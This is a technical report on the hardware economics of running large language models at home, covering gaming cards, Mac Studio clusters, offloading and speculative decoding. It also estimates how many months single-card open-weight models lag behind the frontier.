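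The RTX 5090 can read 1,792 gigabytes per second from its memory. The weights of gittensor-model-hub's version occupy 20.2 gigabytes, but the card needs only one row of the 2.5-gigabyte input table for each token, so it reads about 17.7 gigabytes per token. This limits it to 101 tokens per second for a short text. gittensor-model-hub's *Why this is free speed* reports a measured speed of 81.6 tokens per second, or about 80% of that limit. It gives 92% instead because it counts the whole input table as read for each token. In *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (2026), three inference programs running a different model on the same type of card reached 73–75% of their limit.

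The formula also predicts the effect of longer texts. A cache of 62,000 tokens adds two gigabytes to the data read for each new token, which lowers the limit to 91 tokens per second. The measured speed was 74.3, again about 80% of the limit. At the full 262,144 tokens, the limit would be 68.

Speculative decoding can get around the limit by producing several tokens from a single reading of the weights. A small extra model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps the correct ones, so the output is the same as without the extra model. With this technique, gittensor-model-hub's version averaged almost three tokens per pass and reached 155.8 tokens per second. The gain is greatest for predictable text such as mathematics and code. But the extra model and its cache take up memory, which reduces the longest possible text to about 116,000 tokens.

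These speeds are competitive with those of online services. Willison cites 74 tokens per second for 5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's hosted models, and 184 for 5.6 Luna, another. He got only 15 to 30 from Qwen3.8 27B on a laptop and a small NVIDIA desktop, both of which have much less bandwidth than an RTX 5090.

A mixture-of-experts model reads far less for each token. Its layers contain many small networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. According to *COPE* (2026), Qwen3.5 35B-A3B uses 8 of 256 experts in each of 40 layers, and each expert takes up about 6.3 megabytes at 16 bits. The experts hold about 32 billion of the model's 35 billion parameters, but each token uses only a billion of them. Including the parts that every token uses, about three billion parameters are active.

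At 4.5 bits per weight, three billion parameters take 1.7 gigabytes, so the limit for an RTX 5090 would be over 1,000 tokens per second. Actual speeds are much lower. The Hugging Face user Mosai-Sys reported in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090* an average of about 145 tokens per second for the similar Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, in a setup for texts of up to 192,000 tokens. Part of the gap may come from weights left at 16 bits. If only the experts were at low precision, the card would have to read about 4.6 gigabytes per token, which would limit it to roughly 390 tokens per second.

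Fixed delays probably explain much of the rest. The main processor has to start each of the many small calculations the graphics chip performs, and the resulting delays matter more when reading from memory takes less time. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that these delays limited an H100 running small models for a single user to 27% of its memory bandwidth, while a much slower data-centre chip achieved 81%. A mixture-of-experts model on a gaming card is therefore about twice as fast as a dense one of similar size, rather than ten times as fast.

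### Models too large for the card

If a model does not fit on the card, the software can keep part of it in the PC's main memory. This is called offloading, and it is very slow for dense models. Suppose the card holds 28 gigabytes of the 16-bit Qwen3.8 27B and main memory holds the other 26. Reading the part on the card takes 16 milliseconds per token. Main memory in a typical desktop PC supplies about 90 gigabytes per second, so reading the rest takes 290. The speed falls to about three tokens per second, compared with a limit of 33 if the card could hold everything.

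Mixture-of-experts models suit offloading better, because each token needs only a few of the experts in main memory. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) explains that the software can either copy an expert to the graphics card or have the main processor do that expert's calculation and send back only the result. Copying is worthwhile when the model is reading a prompt, because hundreds of tokens can share each copied expert, but during generation each copy serves a single token. *A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6GB 2011 GPU* (2026) describes a program that therefore reads prompts on the graphics card and generates text on the main processor. This allowed a 2011 card with 6 gigabytes of memory to help run a 35-billion-parameter model.

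*SpecFit* (2026) reports that a mixture-of-experts model on an RTX 4090 generated 2.67 tokens per second when it copied every expert it needed onto the card. It copied about 400 experts per token at 0.78 milliseconds each, which took more than 80% of the time. Keeping some experts on the card and adding a form of speculative decoding raised the speed to 6.70 tokens per second. Speculative decoding helps less here than when the whole model fits on the card, because each guessed token may need different experts.

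The same approach works with a disk in place of main memory. In March 2026 a hobbyist, Dan Woods, ran the 397-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5 397B-A17B on a MacBook Pro with 48 gigabytes of memory. Willison (2026), in *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally*, reported more than 5.5 tokens per second with the experts stored at 2 bits. Woods gave a paper by Apple researchers to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which ran 90 experiments and wrote the program. The 2-bit version broke tool use because the model wrote incorrect punctuation in its commands. A 4-bit version fixed this, running at 4.36 tokens per second and taking up 209 gigabytes on disk.

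The project's notes, republished in fiveangle's *Flashchat*, show where the time went. The model has 60 layers, and the program loaded four 6.75-megabyte experts for each layer, or 1.6 gigabytes per token. The laptop's disk can read 17.5 gigabytes per second, and the operating system kept recently used experts in spare memory, which supplied about 71% of those needed. Even so, loading experts took 2.4 of the 4.3 milliseconds spent on each layer. Attempts to predict the next experts and load them early made the program slower.

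Part of the speed came from Woods reducing the number of experts the model uses per layer from the normal ten to four. With all ten, the program would have had to load 2.5 times as much for every token. Woods reported that the biggest drop in quality came only when he went down to three, but Willison thought the description of the tests lacked detail.

A few days later, Willison (2026) wrote that another hobbyist had run Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, on a MacBook Pro with 96 gigabytes of memory. He gave no speed for that machine, but a third hobbyist got about 1.7 tokens per second on a newer laptop with 128 gigabytes. Someone else ran the 397-billion-parameter model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second. At 1.7 tokens per second, a 500-word answer would take about seven minutes and 20,000 tokens of reasoning more than three hours. All these experiments used Apple devices,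 in which the processor and graphics chip share one pool of memory.

Streaming from disk lets a person run much larger models, but it adds less to what that person can get done. *Qwen3.6-27B* (Willison, 2026) notes that in April 2026 Qwen said its new 27-billion-parameter model beat its 397-billion-parameter one on all major coding tests. *The Desktop Frontier*, a write-up of a talk by Osman (2026), reports that the larger model still did better on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. For coding, a dense 27-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090 is therefore the better choice, and it generates text almost 20 times as fast.

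### Long prompts, many agents and long tasks

The speed of reading a prompt depends on arithmetic throughput, whereas the speed of generating text depends mainly on memory bandwidth. Willison explains in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* that the model has to process every token of the prompt to build the cache before it can start answering. On the RTX 5090, gittensor-model-hub measured 8.5 seconds for a prompt of 62,000 tokens, 26 seconds for 122,000 and 90 seconds for 243,000. Doubling the length from 122,000 tokens more than tripled the time because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. Speculative decoding does not speed up this stage. A 90-second wait is tolerable for a single long document but is a greater problem for an agent that has to read many different ones.

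A card can run several agents at once efficiently as long as their texts are short, because each time it reads the model's weights, it can use them for all the agents, as a data centre does for its users. When handling 16 short requests at once, the RTX 5090 still generated 68 tokens per second for each, and 1,029 in total.

But each agent needs its own cache. The gittensor-model-hub setup has room for a total of about 276,000 tokens, enough for four agents with 62,000 tokens each. Sixteen such agents would need 32 gigabytes of memory for their caches alone. Osman says that eight RTX 3090s, with a total of 192 gigabytes, can run about 15 agents on a 27-billion-parameter model. A single B300 data-centre chip has 288 gigabytes, enough for roughly 130 agents with 62,000 tokens each.

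These limits add up on long tasks. When Willison asked Qwen3.8 27B to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the model took 21 minutes to write 22,276 tokens of reasoning and 3,223 of output. An RTX 5090 would take about five minutes. With reasoning turned off, the drawing took just over two minutes on his machine but was clearly worse. A developer who writes the blog Pedal Assist Coding found that the model gave good results on a Mac Studio but took 15 to 20 times as long as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on some work, mostly because it used so many tokens.

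Agents can use far more tokens. In the vulnerability-reproduction study, two successful runs by Qwen3.8 27B used more than 180,000 tokens each. Generating 180,000 tokens at 75 tokens per second takes 40 minutes, and they would fill more than two-thirds of the longest text the model normally accepts. A task that exceeded this limit would force the agent to discard or summarise some of its earlier work.

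## A trillion-parameter model on four Mac Studios

An RTX 5090 has very fast memory, but only 32 gigabytes of it. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters and takes up more than 600 gigabytes at about 4 bits per weight. In December 2025 two reviewers ran it at 25 to 28 tokens per second on four Mac Studios (Apple's most powerful desktop computers) connected by cables.

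### Unified memory

In a Mac, unlike a gaming PC, the processor and graphics chip share a single pool of memory, called unified memory, so a model can occupy most of the computer's memory and still run on the graphics chip. The M3 Ultra version of the Mac Studio came out in March 2025 with up to 512 gigabytes. Apple (2026) announced its successor, the M5 Ultra, in August 2026, with the same maximum and 50% more bandwidth. The Macs' power figures come from Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026), and their prices from TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*.

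| | RTX 5090 | Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | Mac Studio, M5 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum memory (gigabytes) | 32 | 512 | 512 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 1,792 | 819 | about 1,200 |
| Peak power (watts) | 575 | about 200 | about 300 |
| Lowest price with maximum memory | $1,999 at launch, card only | $9,499 at launch | $22,299 |

Matching the memory of one such Mac would take sixteen RTX 5090s. The cards alone would have cost $32,000 at launch and could draw 9.2 kilowatts.

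The memory shortage has raised the price of the Macs. The M5 Ultra costs $22,299, of which $15,500 is for the upgrade from 96 to 512 gigabytes of memory (Miller, 2026, *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*). The same upgrade cost $4,000 on the M3 Ultra in 2025.

Large memory with moderate bandwidth suits mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K2 Thinking uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, which is about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. The bandwidth of an M3 Ultra would therefore allow up to 51 tokens per second. A dense model of the same size would have to read 500 gigabytes per token, which would limit it to fewer than two tokens per second.

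One machine is enough if the owner accepts lower precision, but higher precision or a larger model requires several. A user of the inference program oMLX compressed the later Kimi K2.6 to 440 gigabytes, about 3.5 bits per weight, and got 22 tokens per second from a single M3 Ultra. The programmer antirez ran another very large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 2 bits and got 10 to 13 tokens per second.

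### Two ways to split a model

The simpler method, pipeline parallelism, splits the model by layers. If a model has 60 layers, each of four Macs stores 15. Each Mac runs its layers and sends the result, typically a few thousand numbers, to the next. The Macs exchange data only a few times per token, so an ordinary network is good enough. But they work in turn, so with a single user three of the four are always idle. The extra Macs provide memory for a larger model but don't make it run faster.

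Tensor parallelism splits every layer, so each Mac stores a quarter of each layer's weights. All four read their shares at the same time, which could in principle make generation four times as fast. However, each Mac computes only part of the result, and they have to combine the parts before continuing. They usually do this twice per layer, or 120 times per token in a 60-layer model.

If each exchange takes 300 microseconds, the exchanges add 36 milliseconds per token, which limits the cluster to 28 tokens per second however fast the chips are. At 50 microseconds each, they add six milliseconds. The cable's capacity hardly matters, because sending 15 kilobytes over Thunderbolt 5, the fast connection on recent Macs, takes about two microseconds.

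*1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* (Geerling, 2025) reports those two delays for Macs before and after a December 2025 operating system update. Before the update, Macs treated a Thunderbolt cable like any other network connection, and the operating system at each end had to handle every message. The update added remote direct memory access (RDMA), which moves data from one machine's memory to another's with very little work by the processor or operating system.

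*Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025) gives Kimi K2's speed as 25 tokens per second with the newer connection and 5 with the older one. The difference is 160 milliseconds per token, much more than 120 exchanges would save at Geerling's figures. Each exchange may involve several messages, or the older connection may have caused other delays.

The four Macs' memory is only loosely a single pool, though reviewers often describe it as one. Geerling measured 50 to 60 gigabits per second over Thunderbolt, or about 7 gigabytes per second, less than 1% of the speed at which an M3 Ultra reads its own memory. Each Mac therefore has to store and read its own share of the weights, and only intermediate results travel over the cables.

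The wiring also limits the size of a cluster. Geerling knew of no Thunderbolt 5 switch, so for the lowest delay every Mac needs a cable to every other one, which means six cables for four machines. According to MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster*, the next practical size is eight, because the model's dimensions have to divide evenly. Eight Macs wired this way would need seven ports each, but the M5 Ultra Mac Studio has six. They could form a ring instead, but Apple's *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX* explains that messages would then have to pass through the machines in between, which adds delay.

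### Geerling's test

Jeff Geerling, who tests computer hardware on his blog and YouTube channel, borrowed four M3 Ultra Mac Studios from Apple. Two had 512 gigabytes of memory and cost $11,699 each, and two had 256 gigabytes and cost $8,099 each. These prices included larger disks than the basic models. Together the four machines had 1.5 terabytes of memory and cost just under $40,000, which Geerling said he could not justify spending.

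He compared two open-source programs. Llama.cpp splits a model by layers and did not support RDMA. Exo did, and its new version came out the same day as his article. AppleInsider reported the speeds from his charts, in tokens per second:

| Model and program | One Mac | Two Macs | Four Macs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, llama.cpp | 20.4 | 17.2 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3 235B, Exo | 19.5 | 26.2 | 31.9 |
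| DeepSeek V3.1 (671 billion parameters), Exo | 21.1 | 27.8 | 32.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (1 trillion), llama.cpp | does not fit | 18.5 | not reported |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Exo | does not fit | 21.6 | 28.3 |

In llama.cpp, Qwen3 ran slower with each added Mac, as one would expect when the machines take turns and also wait for the network. Geerling was surprised that DeepSeek V3.1 ran slightly faster with a second machine.

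Exo became faster as machines were added, but four were only about 1.6 times as fast as one. The Qwen3 results closely fit a pattern where about 27 milliseconds of the work per token can be divided among the machines and about 24 milliseconds cannot. DeepSeek V3.1 gives similar numbers. If this pattern held, even an unlimited number of Macs would reach only about 40 tokens per second. Adding machines therefore mainly allows larger models to fit, with a modest gain in speed.

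The cluster was unreliable. Geerling was using prerelease software. RDMA worked well at times, but he was glad to have a script that could restart all four machines at once. Exo sometimes failed to load a model. When he ran a standard supercomputing test over Thunderbolt without RDMA, both Macs involved crashed after about a minute. He also had reservations about Exo's developers, who had stopped communicating for a while and then built the new version in private.

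Weinbach tested the same configuration, also supplied by Apple, and got about 25 tokens per second from Kimi K2 Thinking at a peak of under 450 watts. Other users have since built their own clusters. UMFT, a Romanian medical university, reported a stable cluster of four Mac Studios in *EXO deployment on Mac Studio network with MLX RDMA over Thunderbolt 5* (2026). In Hugging Face's *Tensor-Parallel Serving Across Two Mac Studios*, a user describes getting two M3 Ultras working together after "many hours and several reboots". Setup has since become somewhat easier. Geerling had to enter a command in recovery mode to turn on RDMA, but by mid-2026 it was an ordinary setting.

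### Newer machines and larger models

In October 2026 Apple published its own tests of the M5 Ultra. A single machine generated text 1.6 times as fast as an M3 Ultra and started answering up to 4.6 times as fast, because the new chip has dedicated circuits for the matrix multiplication that dominates prompt processing.

Four M5 Ultras ran Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model from Meta, at just over 36 tokens per second with 8,192 tokens of text. At 4 bits the model takes up 493 gigabytes, slightly too much for one machine once working memory is added. It uses 42 billion parameters per token, or about 25 gigabytes, so four machines reading in parallel could in theory reach about 190 tokens per second. The cluster achieved less than a fifth of that. Dense models gain more from clustering because reading weights takes up more of their running time. Apple found that four M3 Ultras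 ran a 27-billion-parameter model almost three times as fast as one.

Kimi K3, also from Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The only account of it running on a Mac cluster at usable speed is second-hand, from MindStudio, a company that sells software for building AI applications. MindStudio describes a test by Alex Ziskind, who reviews hardware for running AI, on four Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. These were evidently M3 Ultras, since MindStudio says Apple has discontinued the machine. The cluster processed prompts at 238 tokens per second and generated text at 14.7.

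Ziskind used a compressed version of 817 gigabytes, which averages about 2.4 bits for each of the model's 2.8 trillion weights. MindStudio gives the original's size as 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per weight. It also calls the original an 8-bit model, but that would take up 2.8 terabytes. Two-bit versions of smaller models often lose a lot of accuracy. Very large models may lose less, and antirez says that DeepSeek V4 Pro "resists very well" at 2 bits, but neither account includes a systematic comparison. The original weights would fit into the cluster's two terabytes of memory, but the machines would have to read almost twice as much per token.

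If the M5 Ultra's gains on single machines carried over to clusters, a cluster of four would run the compressed K3 at about 23 tokens per second and process prompts at up to 1,100 tokens per second. With 512 gigabytes each, the four machines would cost $89,196.

### Compared with a data centre

Ziskind asked the cluster to build a web application with mock data and automated tests, and it took about four hours. Abacus AI, an online service that used GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, produced a comparable result in about 15 minutes. The two runs used different models as well as different hardware, and the models may have needed very different numbers of tokens.

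Generation speed probably explains only part of the gap. One version of GPT-5.6 produces 74 tokens per second, five times as many as the cluster, but the service finished sixteen times as fast. Slow prompt reading is a likely cause of the rest, since coding agents repeatedly read files and program output. At 238 tokens per second, the cluster would need more than four minutes to read a 62,000-token prompt that an RTX 5090 running a 27-billion-parameter model reads in 8.5 seconds.

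The cluster is also an expensive way to produce tokens. A commenter on the forum Hacker News says hosted K3 costs $3 per million prompt tokens and $15 per million generated tokens. The table compares these prices with the cost of tokens from Ziskind's cluster. The cluster's cost is based on MindStudio's figure of about $16,000 per machine, a five-year lifespan, a power draw of 450 watts, and electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

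| Cost per million tokens | Cluster in constant use | Cluster used three hours a day | Hosted K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | $29 | about $220 | $15 |
| Prompt | $1.80 | about $14 | $3 |

A cluster that only processed new prompts, around the clock, would cost less than a hosted service, but few owners have that much text to process. Weinbach also concluded that buying tokens is cheaper.

Data centres are cheaper because many users share each reading of the weights. A mixture-of-experts model needs a large number of users for this to work well, since two users' tokens mostly pass through different experts. On the single M3 Ultra running Kimi K2.6, four simultaneous requests raised total output only from 22 to 40.5 tokens per second, or about 10 per user. With hundreds of users, each expert that a chip reads serves several tokens.

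SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* reports 1,622 tokens per second for each of AMD's MI355X data-centre chips on a coding workload, with each user getting 50 tokens per second, at a cost of $0.26 per million tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports 8,047 tokens per second for each chip in an NVIDIA GB300 system at the same speed per user. If these totals include prompt tokens, the chips' advantage over Ziskind's cluster in generated text is much smaller than the totals suggest, because coding agents process far more text than they generate. Each user still gets text more than three times as fast as the only user of Ziskind's cluster.

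These prices would matter less if restrictions on data centres made hosted models scarce. The cluster's owner could still generate about 1.3 million tokens a day.

### Whether such machines are widely held

The floor argument starts from hardware that many people already own. High-memory Macs are so expensive that they must be far rarer than the roughly 37 million gaming cards with at least 16 gigabytes. *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* (Dent, 2026) found that even an $11,299 version justified its higher price over the lesser M5 Max only for "select buyers". The cheapest new cluster for Muse Spark Open, four Macs with 256 gigabytes each, costs about $43,000.

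Weinbach thinks hardly anyone would buy four Mac Studios for personal use, but notes that film production companies and engineering teams often give one to each employee. These organisations could connect machines they already have. They would fit the first premise of the floor argument, since they bought the hardware for other work, but only if their machines had enough memory. The standard M5 Ultra has 96 gigabytes, so even four of them could not hold Muse Spark Open at 4 bits.

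People with cheaper computers can still run these models, but very slowly. A project described in Hugging Face's *Waste engine* streams Kimi K3 from a laptop's disk, as hobbyists had done with Kimi K2.5. The Hacker News commenter doubted that anyone would get useful work done at such speeds. On the hardware many people own, then, K3 is closer to a demonstration than to a working tool.

The supply of large-memory Macs is also much easier to restrict than that of gaming cards, because it depends on one company. Apple stopped offering the 512-gigabyte M3 Ultra in March 2026 and the 256-gigabyte version by May, and did not sell a 512-gigabyte machine again until late October. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* reported a wait of 13 to 15 weeks for an M5 Ultra. A government could keep such machines off the market by limiting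 the memory in new computers, without restricting the computers people already own.

Finding the existing machines would be harder. A cluster of four M3 Ultras uses about 500 watts at its peak, according to heise's *AI Cluster*, less than a single RTX 5090 under full load. The cluster needs no special cooling or electrical supply, and each machine in it is an ordinary office computer.

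## How long frontier capability takes to reach a gaming card

An RTX 5090 can run a model of about 30 billion parameters, and developers keep fitting more capability into models of that size. Analysts describe the result as a lag, the time between a frontier model reaching some level of performance and a model that fits on one gaming card matching it. Since nobody can take back a downloaded model, the lag roughly measures how long a government has to act after a capability first appears.

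### Epoch AI's 2025 estimate

In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on NVIDIA's top gaming card with the best models of any kind. It estimated the memory a model needs by adding up its weights at about 4 bits each, a key-value cache for 8,000 tokens (about 7 gigabytes) and other software (about 2 gigabytes). This gave a limit of 28 billion parameters while the 24-gigabyte RTX 4090 was the top card, and 40 billion once the RTX 5090 replaced it.

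The second limit, 40 billion parameters, is still about right because two differences from Epoch AI's assumptions roughly cancel out. The cache of Qwen3.8 27B needs less than 0.3 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens, which would leave room for a larger model. But the model's 4-bit version for the RTX 5090 averages 0.75 bytes per parameter, compared with the 0.54 that Epoch AI assumed.

Epoch AI fitted two straight lines for each of four performance measures, one to the scores of the leading small models over time and another to those of the frontier models. The lag is the average distance between the lines, in months.

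| Measure | What it covers | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions that experts can answer and most other people cannot | 7.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across many subjects | 7.3 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several tests | 6.3 |
| LM Arena | Ratings from users who compare two models' answers | 12.4 |

LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024, seven months earlier.

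The first three results agree closely but are not independent, because the Intelligence Index included both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The lag on LM Arena was longer but shrinking, as small models gained 125 rating points a year there, compared with 80 for frontier models.

### The same comparison in 2026

Epoch AI's data end in August 2025. Later scores come from several sources, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The table matches models that fit on an RTX 5090 with earlier frontier models that scored similarly.

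| Single-card model | Measure and score | Frontier model with a similar score | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B (by April 2026) | GPQA-Diamond, 86% | Grok 4, July 2025 (87%) | up to 9 months |
| Qwen3.5 27B (by April 2026) | Intelligence Index, 42 | GPT-5 at medium effort, August 2025 (42) | up to 8 months |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B (February 2026) | ECI, 144 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 (145) | 11 months |
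| Qwen3.8 27B (August 2026) | Intelligence Index, 52 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 (indirect match) | 8 months |

The first two rows use scores from Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). Another frontier model may have reached 42 before GPT-5 did, which would make the second lag longer. The third row combines Epoch AI's record of the frontier with its *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*, which covers Alibaba's online version of the model.

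The last row relies on an indirect comparison. Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the model one point behind GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities resembled those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. If the two Chinese models are as close in general as they are on the Intelligence Index, then Qwen 3.8 27B, the best single-card model of August 2026, was eight months behind the frontier. It also scored five points more than Alibaba's previous flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, which scored 47 according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

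The 2026 results therefore stay within Epoch AI's range of 6 to 12 months. But they all measure the lag at the small model's release, and the lag grows until someone releases a better small model. By December 2026, Qwen3.8 27B was a year behind by the same measure. *Fits On A Second-Hand Graphics Card* (Hermes, 2026) reported that a possible successor, Qwen4 35B-A3B, came out on 4 December, too recently for independent scores to be available.

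Artificial Analysis has since replaced the tests in its index with harder ones, which lowered Qwen3.8 27B's score from 52 to 20. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka points out that scores from different versions of the index reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

The capability gap can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. The frontier advanced by about 14 ECI points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The best score then rose from 159 in April 2026 to 173 by the end of the year, about 14 points in eight months or less. If this faster pace continues, an eight-month lag will mean a larger gap in capability than it did before.

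### Open-weight models of any size

Larger open-weight models follow the frontier more closely. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that they had lagged by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026 it estimated a lag of four months for the year to date, or 8 ECI points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For each day from January to May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the frontier was not clearly better. Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6 on the ECI in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). By score alone, it was five months behind, because Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November. But ECI scores are uncertain by several points, and Epoch AI counts a model as having caught up unless the older one is significantly better. Requiring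 a strictly higher score would raise the average lag from four months to six.

On the same scale, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model was 11 months behind. After an open-weight model of any size reaches a capability, fitting that capability onto one card therefore seems to take roughly another five to seven months.

For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6–7 months in October 2026, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier found 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

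None of the models behind these shorter lags fits on a gaming card. The table shows the memory their weights would need at exactly 4 bits per weight, though real files are larger.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits (GB) | Home hardware that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 | One gaming card with 24 GB or more |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 | One Mac Studio with 512 GB |
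| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 500 | One such Mac at about 3.5 bits, or two |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | 850 | Two such Macs |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 | Four such Macs |

GLM-5.3 appears beside GLM-5.2 because Z.ai built both on the same base model (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a program that runs a 1.5-terabyte model with only 25 gigabytes of main memory, but slowly.

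Among home users, the few who own very expensive Macs are perhaps four to seven months behind the frontier, while those with a top gaming card are perhaps eight to eleven months behind.

### Reasons to think the real lag is longer

Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or by training on similar questions. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that small open-weight models were especially likely to be tuned this way, so the lag in everyday use might be somewhat longer than the lag it measured.

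CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how large the effect can be. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test in which models fix real software faults, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On an unpublished CAISI test, in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished test. Difficulty may explain part of the contrast, since scores on an easier test tend to bunch near the top.

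The same pattern appears across a wider set of 17 benchmarks. In 2026, open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind the frontier on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones, so public tests would understate the lag by almost half. If single-card models are affected to the same degree, their real lag is well over a year, though nobody seems to have measured it on private tests.

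Small models are clearly worse at recalling facts. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 at medium effort scored −10, even though they had the same overall score. The 397-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family scored −30. Artificial Analysis concludes that longer reasoning can't close this gap, because factual recall improves with the number of parameters. Home users can partly compensate by letting the model search the web or a collection of documents.

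The evidence on long tasks is mixed. On Artificial Analysis's agent tests, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 and GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46. AISI's longer tests were less favourable to open-weight models. One simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, whereas on short cybersecurity tasks it had matched models only four months older.

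DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a bigger difference between the short tasks and the network attack. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even at release. AISI regards these longer tests as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stops because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. According to The Decoder, another study of cybersecurity tasks compared models by how long the tasks would take a person and found open models about 5.7 months behind.

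All the open-weight models in these cybersecurity comparisons are too large for a gaming card, so single-card models' lag is less certain on long tasks than on exam questions, and probably longer. People at home also usually run single-card models at 4 bits, which can make tool calls fail more often.

Every estimate of this lag is limited to models that analysts can test, and companies don't always release their best ones, so the true frontier may be further ahead. The estimates also cover only capabilities that open-weight models have already matched. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI says its estimate of 4 to 7 months does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

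### Why small models catch up so quickly

Better training methods are part of the explanation. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that better algorithms cut the computation needed to run a model at a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. A model can do the same work with fewer total or active parameters.

Developers also train small models for much longer than they used to. A given amount of training computation produces the best results at a particular ratio of data to parameters. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that recent open-weight models used about 20 times that ratio. A larger model trained on less data would have performed better for the same training computation, but the developer pays for training only once, and everyone who runs the model benefits from its smaller size.

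Post-training can improve a model without making it larger. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and said all the gains came from more post-training.

Distillation transfers ability from a stronger model, called the teacher, to a weaker one, called the student. The developer has the teacher answer many questions, usually with its reasoning written out, and discards answers that are wrong or badly written. The developer then trains the student to predict each token of the remaining text. A developer who has the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the text alone because they show how likely the teacher was to produce each alternative.

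Finding a good line of reasoning by trial and error takes many attempts, most of which fail. A smaller student model can skip that search by learning from a larger model's successes. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used its large reasoning model R1 to train several smaller models. In Epoch AI's data, the version based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 47% for the ordinary Qwen2.5 32B of September 2024. Within days, a team led by Stanford researchers reached 60% with s1-32B, trained on only 1,000 questions with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models.

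Epoch AI names distillation as one cause of the short lag but does not estimate how much it contributes. Distillation works best when the teacher model is clearly better than the student model. If frontier development stopped, small models could keep learning from the existing teachers for a while, but the benefit would shrink as they caught up.

Gaming cards have improved too, though the step from 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory is small compared with the changes in the models.

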